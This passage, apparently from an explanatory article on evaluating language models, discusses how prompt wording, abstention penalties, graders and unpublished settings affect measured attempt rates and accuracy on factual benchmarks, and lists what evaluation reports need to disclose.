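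The curve can also be used to calculate the score for any penalty. Moon notes that when abstaining earns credit equal to the threshold, a model's gain over always abstaining is its attempt rate multiplied by its accuracy on attempted questions minus the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, answering its best 20% of questions earns A a higher score than always abstaining, but earns B a lower one.

Comparisons of real models often lack results at matching attempt rates. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini perform about equally when both answer nearly every SimpleQA question. But GPT-5-mini attempts only 37% of the bare questions, and Kalai and colleagues report no result for o4-mini near that rate, where it could be better or worse than GPT-5-mini.

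Testing a model at several penalties doesn't always produce a curve. The next table shows Moon's averages for 12 versions of small open models, first when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, and then when Moon applied the threshold outside the model, using the model's own estimate of its chance of being right.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: attempted | Right | Threshold outside the model: attempted | Right |
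|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the "I abstain" line, the three results fall at almost the same point. Wang and colleagues also largely failed to move models along the curve. When they added a sentence telling models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain, abstention rates barely changed.

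In such cases, a tester can still draw a curve by collecting an answer and a confidence score for every question, then discarding the least confident answers step by step. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares confidence measures this way, and the measure with the higher curve is better. But the curve shows how well the confidence scores rank the answers, so it isn't evidence that the model adjusts to a penalty.

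Comparing methods at equal attempt rates can also change the explanation of a result. Moon's outside threshold scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line at 0.5. When Moon matched the number of questions answered, the outside threshold was only 2 to 4 points more accurate, a difference that chance could explain. Its higher score probably came from answering more questions, since there is little sign that it was better at choosing which ones to answer.

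### A crossed experiment

A tester can separate the effects of model, questions, instruction and grader by testing every combination of them, which is called a crossed experiment. For example, six models could answer 500 questions from each of three benchmarks under 13 prompts: the bare question, three wordings of a guess instruction, and three wordings for each of three penalties. That makes 117,000 replies. Two grading models then label every reply, so any difference between their labels comes from the graders.

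This is about as large as the test of 12 models on one question set that Epoch AI ran to choose its guess instruction. It is also affordable, since Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 to collect about 173,000 answers (derived) from four leading models and run the consistency checks.

The tester should repeat some prompts to see how much the replies vary by chance, and should check that each repeat produces a new reply. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent grading requests several times through a gateway service, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as stored copies of the first response, which would have made the graders look almost perfectly consistent.

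Moon's study comes closest to the full design for factual questions. It tests every combination of model, stated threshold and reply format on questions from two datasets, and checks a sample of the labels with a second grading model. It doesn't include leading commercial models, which may respond quite differently to penalties.

### Splitting the variation

A crossed experiment gives one attempt rate for each combination of model (M), question set (Q), instruction (I) and grader (G). The total variation among these rates is a sum:

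Var(attempt rate) = σ²(M) + σ²(Q) + σ²(I) + σ²(G) + σ²(M×Q) + σ²(M×I) + σ²(M×G) + σ²(rest)

Each σ² is the variance from one source. The first four terms are average effects. For instance, σ²(I) is large if an instruction raises every model's attempt rate by a similar amount. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, and σ²(M×I) is large if the same instruction changes some models' attempt rates much more than others'. The last term includes the remaining interactions and the changes between repeated runs.

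An instruction that adds 20 points to every model's rate can't change their order, but one that affects some models more than others (an interaction) can. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, therefore recommends different measures of reliability for rankings and absolute claims. Only interactions with the thing being ranked count as error in a ranking, while average effects also count for an absolute claim such as "this model abstains on 30% of questions".

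The results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini under two prompts, with one question set and one grader, are enough for a small version of the calculation. The shares in each row are derived from four results and describe only those results.

| Measure | Model | Instruction | Model × instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 12% | 38% | 50% |

Half of the variation in accuracy comes from the interaction between model and prompt, which is why the two models swapped ranks when told to guess. Other pairs of models would give different shares, and these two differ unusually widely in their willingness to answer.

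Averaging over more wordings or graders reduces the corresponding interaction, but adding questions does not. Anand shows this for benchmarks in which a model grades open-ended replies from 0 to 5. On one of them, MT-Bench, a single current grader could not reach the conventional reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions, while five graders reached it with 30. Short factual answers are easier to grade, so the interaction with the grader is probably much smaller for them, but it won't be spread evenly across answers. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only the grading model, an average of 4.1% of all verdicts changed, compared with 36.5% of verdicts on ambiguous answers.

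The result also depends on which prompts the tester treats as interchangeable. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, using four prompt wordings. The wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until they were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%.

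Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the answer format. By the same reasoning, a tester shouldn't average results from a bare question with results from a question that includes an instruction to guess, since the two measure different things. Three wordings of the guess instruction are interchangeable, so the variation among them is a fair estimate of the error from choosing only one.

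### Two benchmarks that disagree

In this invented example, benchmark X's prompts contain only the question, while benchmark Y's also include an instruction to guess. Both report accuracy and have enough questions that chance has little effect on the results. They rank three models differently, so a tester reruns X with Y's instruction. The last two columns show two possible outcomes.

| Model | X, bare question | Y, guess instruction | X with Y's instruction, outcome 1 | X with Y's instruction, outcome 2 |
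|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 48% | 46% | 38% |
| B | 42% | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| C | 38% | 40% | 39% | 40% |

X originally ranks the models B, C, A, and Y ranks them A, B, C. In the first outcome, X's new ranking matches Y's, so the difference in instructions caused the disagreement. When X asked its questions without an instruction, model A abstained on half of them, though it could answer about a fifth of that half correctly.

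In the second outcome, A gains only three points and stays last on X. The two benchmarks still rank A differently when they use the same instruction, so the instruction doesn't explain the difference. If they also share a grader and the same settings, the remaining explanation is that their questions differ. Perhaps Y has more software questions, and A does better on those.

The published scores, in the first two columns, are identical in both cases, so nobody could use them to predict which outcome to expect. Both outcomes are realistic. Model A was right on 22% of its new answers in the first case and 6% in the second, similar to the real figures of about 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9% for GPT-5-mini.

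Two benchmarks agreeing under a common prompt doesn't show that the prompt is the right one. If the tester had given the models only the questions from each benchmark, with no added instructions, A might have come last on both, and the benchmarks would still have agreed, but with a different model first.

### Is a common prompt fair?

The main argument for identical wording is that it stops anyone from choosing a prompt to favour a model. If developers could each pick a prompt for their own model, they could try many and report the best score. Messing estimates the expected gain as the spread of the scores multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of tries. If a model's accuracy varied across wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best of nine would add about 3 points by luck alone (derived). A tester can prevent this by fixing one wording for all models before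 seeing the scores.

But the same words can affect models differently. Moon's line offering "I abstain" raised abstention by 88 points in OLMo 2 and by 16 in Granite-3.3-8B, at the same stated threshold (both derived). Which model shifts more can also depend on how a claim is presented. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) presented a claimed answer in different ways to models that look up evidence. When a user insisted on the claim and the evidence was neutral, abstention rose by 41 points in gpt-oss and barely changed in Gemma. When the claim appeared as a confident earlier reply by the assistant, abstention fell by 32 points in Gemma and only 7 in gpt-oss.

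Those were search tasks, and the insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so a reply that it couldn't confirm the claim counted as an abstention. The effects may differ in size on SimpleQA, but the pattern is still a problem for anyone hoping to find one neutral sentence.

Using the same wording for every model can also favor the models the tester used to choose it. A later model might take "This is a guessing game" less literally than the 12 models Epoch AI tried it on. Testers can check for this by looking at the abstention rate. If a new model still declines 20% of the questions after being told to guess, the instruction hasn't worked on it.

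Testing with several prompt wordings removes much of the error that comes from relying on one. In Moon's study, five ways of stating the abstention rule at a threshold of 0.75, one of which also asked for brevity, gave average abstention rates from 9% to 35%. The standard deviation of these rates is about 11 points, while the sampling error with 500 questions would be about 2 points for a model that abstains 20% of the time (both derived). A report based on one wording would show only the sampling error. Even an average over five wordings would be uncertain by about 5 points (derived). Leading models may be less sensitive to wording, but a tester can't know that from a single prompt.

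Messing shows that an error estimate can be misleadingly small when it comes from only one grader and one prompt. In a simulation based on votes between pairs of chatbot replies, intervals calculated this way were supposed to contain the average over all graders and prompts 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because adding data narrowed the intervals around the result of one particular setup.

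Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave older open models multiple-choice questions under several prompt structures. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX-20B varied by about half a point, but its answer changed at least once on 52% of the questions. Any two prompts may differ on fewer questions than that, because the share counts changes across all the prompts and can only rise as testers add more. Given these changes, a tester should keep the results for each question, especially when estimating how many right answers an instruction removed.

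The best reason to keep the bare question is that users rarely say how an error will be scored. An instruction to guess makes it easier to compare models' recall, but hides how much they differ in their default willingness to answer. Epoch AI retired its bare-question scores, which makes sense for an index of capability. A tester with a broader purpose should publish both results separately, because a merged figure would describe neither recall nor default behaviour.

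Even a bare question only approximates ordinary use. Epoch AI leaves the system prompt empty for every model it tests, whereas a consumer chatbot usually has a long one and may search the web. Epoch AI's results show how a model behaves by default when a program calls it directly, which is closer to what a developer sees than to what a chatbot's customers see.

### What a report has to disclose

An attempt rate is hard to interpret if readers can't reconstruct how the tester got it, so a report needs at least the following information.

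| Disclosure | What readers need it for |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, including the system prompt and any required reply format | To see whether the prompt encouraged guessing or abstaining |
| Model version, test date, reasoning setting, temperature, length limit and tools | To tell a change in the model from a change in its settings |
| Grading rules in full, with the examples | To see how hedged and partial answers count |
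| Grading model, its version and settings, and its agreement with human labels | To estimate the error in each label |
| Raw counts of every label for each model and prompt, including failed replies | To calculate any other metric |
| Number of repeats and the spread across wordings | To judge whether a difference is larger than the noise |

"Default settings" is an incomplete description because defaults differ between models and can change. Epoch AI uses each developer's default temperature, which applies the same rule to every model but means they run at different temperatures. Using defaults or setting one temperature for all models is defensible as long as the report gives the values.

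Grading rules affect the measured abstention rate even when the prompt is public. In Moon's study, with the stated rule and no "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence. The grading model counted another 7.7% as abstentions based on their content. More than a third of the measured abstentions therefore depended on how the grader read the whole reply (derived).

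Papers often leave out details of how grading was done. Anand examined papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language model to grade competing systems. About 91% named the grading model, but only 39% gave its exact version and 20% said whether the evaluation had been repeated. These percentages are approximate because a model did most of the classification, and manual spot checks agreed with it about 88% of the time. The papers also covered all kinds of graded benchmarks, not just factual ones.

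Unpublished test settings can make it impossible to explain why two scores for the same model differ. Anthropic reported that a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects a difference in settings, but says it couldn't find the exact cause because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

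Failed replies, such as answers in the wrong format, also need a separate count. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on the same four-option test, where random guessing would score 25%, because Epoch AI's program gave incorrectly formatted answers no points. On a factual benchmark, a program might record such failures as errors or as abstentions, and only the raw counts would show which.

Publishing the replies themselves is better still. Epoch AI does this for most of the tests it runs, behind a barrier that keeps bots from collecting the questions. Google has retired the model that first graded AA-Omniscience, so nobody can repeat that grading exactly. But anyone who had the original replies could regrade them with the current grader and measure how much the switch changed the scores.
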